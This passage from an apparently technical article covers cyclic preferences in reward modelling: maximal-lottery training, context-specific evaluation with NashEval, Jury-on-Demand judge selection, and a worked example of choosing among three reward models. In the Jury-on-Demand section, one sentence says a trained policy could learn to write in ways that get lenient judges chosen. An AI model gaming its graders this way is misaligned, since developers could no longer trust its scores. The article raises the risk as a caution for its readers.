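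Huang and colleagues report a larger gain with their hybrid. On Arena-Hard, the policy trained with the hybrid and a new training schedule won 46.8% of comparisons, against 40.9% with Bradley-Terry and 42.1% with the General Preference Model. But it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from representing cycles, because the schedule changes how much the cyclic term counts. In round $t$ of training, it multiplies the cyclic term by $1 - 1/\sqrt{t}$ and the score difference by $1 + 1/\sqrt{t}$. The cyclic term has no weight in the first round and only 42% of its normal weight in the third, which produced the 46.8% result.

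### The case for and against randomized answers

If no answer beats all the others, a policy that always gives the same answer would lose a majority vote to some alternative. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) argue in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that a policy should then randomize. They trained small language models to name a favorite color, using 2,048 artificial comparisons. In one test, three out of five people ranked blue first, then red, then green, and the other two ranked red first, then green, then blue. Blue was the majority's favorite, but standard training produced a policy that almost always said red, because red won more comparisons in total. Training toward a maximal lottery produced a policy that said blue.

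When the researchers removed green, standard training switched from red to blue, although nobody had changed their mind about those two colors. In a third test, the preferences formed Condorcet's cycle. The lottery policy named each color about a third of the time, while standard training settled on one arbitrary color because of small errors in the learned scores.

Another argument for Nash learning is based on how much people benefit. Halpern and colleagues report that it reaches the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee from one comparison per annotator. This guarantee covers the worst case, so another method may still do better for a particular population.

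But randomizing is a poor way to protect minorities. Liu and colleagues also proved that the equilibrium mixes answers only if no answer beats all the others. If 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% another, the equilibrium policy always gives the majority's answer. Shi and colleagues show that changing the payoffs can't fully solve this problem, because no smooth payoff that a developer could learn from pairwise preferences guarantees a single equilibrium with the desired proportions, such as 60% and 40%.

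Randomizing can also do harm when the cycle comes from mistakes. In the earlier example where people overlooked C's error, the equilibrium policy would write C, the worst answer, 54% of the time. An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit would rank A first. So before randomizing, a developer needs some evidence that the cycle reflects preferences people would keep after checking the answers.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what people's choices between pairs of texts reveal about their preferences, and that a good answer depends on the setting. A joke that suits a comedy show may be inappropriate at work. If the setting explains the cycle, the developer should tell the policy the setting instead of randomizing over the answers.

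Near-copies are also a problem in open-ended text, where a policy can phrase one answer in thousands of ways. Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies, unlike exact copies, can change a maximal lottery no matter how similar they are.

### An overseer for each context

A cycle in the pooled results may disappear when the developer looks at each kind of prompt separately. *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) introduces NashEval, which predicts a separate lottery for each context, such as a prompt or a group of users. The method first estimates the context's margin matrix, correcting for the fact that most records compare only a few of the candidates. It then trains a second model to predict the equilibrium directly, so the developer doesn't have to solve a new game for every prompt.

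The game can also account for costs, effectively by subtracting the difference in two candidates' costs from the margin between them. The developer has to decide how much winning margin a given amount of money is worth. If A beats B by 0.10 but the developer sets A's extra cost at 0.15, B comes out ahead by 0.05.

Ma and colleagues tested NashEval on ten language models with 8,742 prompts, and on five driving agents in 256 settings. Three judges, each with consistent preferences, supplied the comparisons. The table shows the average margin by which the best-informed opponent could beat each method's choice, so lower is better:

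| Method | Language models | Driving agents |
|---|---|---|
| NashEval | 0.380 | 0.066 |
| Best Bradley-Terry method with contexts | 0.395 | 0.099 |
| One maximal lottery for all contexts | 0.423 | 0.105 |

For language models, even NashEval's choices would lose about 69% of comparisons with the best-informed opponent. In a direct comparison, one of the Bradley-Terry methods slightly beat NashEval, by 0.014. The gain from using context was clearer for the driving agents. None of the candidates were reward models, so the size of the benefit for choosing overseers is unknown.

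Li and colleagues use context to choose judges. Their method, Jury-on-Demand, has a pool of ten judges, each paired with a small statistical model that predicts whether the judge will agree with human experts, using features such as the answer's length, vocabulary and topic. For each answer, the method picks the judges with the highest predicted reliability and averages their grades, giving more weight to those with higher predictions.

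The method raised the correlation with experts from 0.63 for the best single judge to 0.68 on the task of checking answers against retrieved documents. It needs human grades to train its predictions. Its training transferred only partly to new subjects, and it became less reliable on longer answers. The developer pays for several judge calls per answer, although the best jury for this task had only three members.

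Jury-on-Demand's grades can't form a cycle, but its choice of judges depends on the answer, so a strict jury may grade one answer and a lenient jury another. Li and colleagues tried to correct for strictness and found that the correction sometimes increased the bias. A policy trained on these grades could also learn to write in ways that get lenient judges chosen.

### A worked choice among three reward models

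Suppose a developer trains three policies, one with each of the reward models A, B and C, and compares each pair of policies on a separate set of 200 prompts. A's policy beats B's on 120 prompts, B's beats C's on 118, and C's beats A's on 122.

The developer should first check whether noise could explain the cycle, which takes only a short calculation. With 200 contests, the standard error of a win rate is about 3.5 percentage points. All three leads are more than 2.5 standard errors above an even split, so luck in the contests probably doesn't explain the cycle among these policies. The cycle may still come from luck in training, since each reward model trained only one policy. Ruling that out would require repeating the training runs, which is likely to cost far more than any of the other steps.

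Next, the developer tests all three policies on the same 1,000 new prompts, in the proportions expected from users. This takes 3,000 answers and 3,000 comparisons, or 6,000 judge calls if the judge sees both orders. Suppose half the prompts are about code and half are general chat. The results, with a split by context that needs no further comparisons, are:

| | All prompts | Chat | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
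| A beats B | 55% | 52% | 58% |
| B beats C | 54% | 42% | 66% |
| C beats A | 56% | 68% | 44% |

The cycle remains in the shared test's overall results but disappears within each context. C's policy beats the other two on chat, and A's beats the other two on code. If the developer chose this split after looking at the results, they should confirm it on new prompts, which requires another test.

Before choosing, the developer should check all three reward models against human labels. Suppose three people each label the same 400 pairs of answers, including pairs where the shorter answer is better. At two minutes per label, this takes 40 hours. The standard error of a reward model's accuracy is then about 2 percentage points, which is small enough to reject a poor reward model but too large to rank three similar ones. If C failed because it scored long answers too highly, the developer could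 drop it, and A would beat its only remaining rival.

If all three pass, the developer can train one policy using C's scores for chat prompts and A's scores for code. This requires another training run. The developer also needs to compare the new policy with the three originals, because their win rates don't show how well a policy trained on both reward models will do.

If the split doesn't hold up on new prompts, or the developer can't reliably tell the contexts apart, the choice is between one policy and a mixture. C's policy has the smallest worst loss, since B's beats it only 54% of the time. A maximal lottery would use A's policy for 27% of prompts, B's for 40% and C's for 33%. This would raise the lowest win rate against any of the three from 46% to 50%, but the developer would have to store, update and check three policies instead of one. Most developers would probably do better to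 use C's policy alone than to take on that extra work for four percentage points.

Mixing would help more if the cycle were stronger, but the gain is limited. With a consistent reference evaluator, the weakest lead in the cycle can't exceed 66.7%. The policy that loses that matchup therefore wins at least a third of its comparisons with either rival, so mixing can raise the lowest win rate by at most 17 percentage points.
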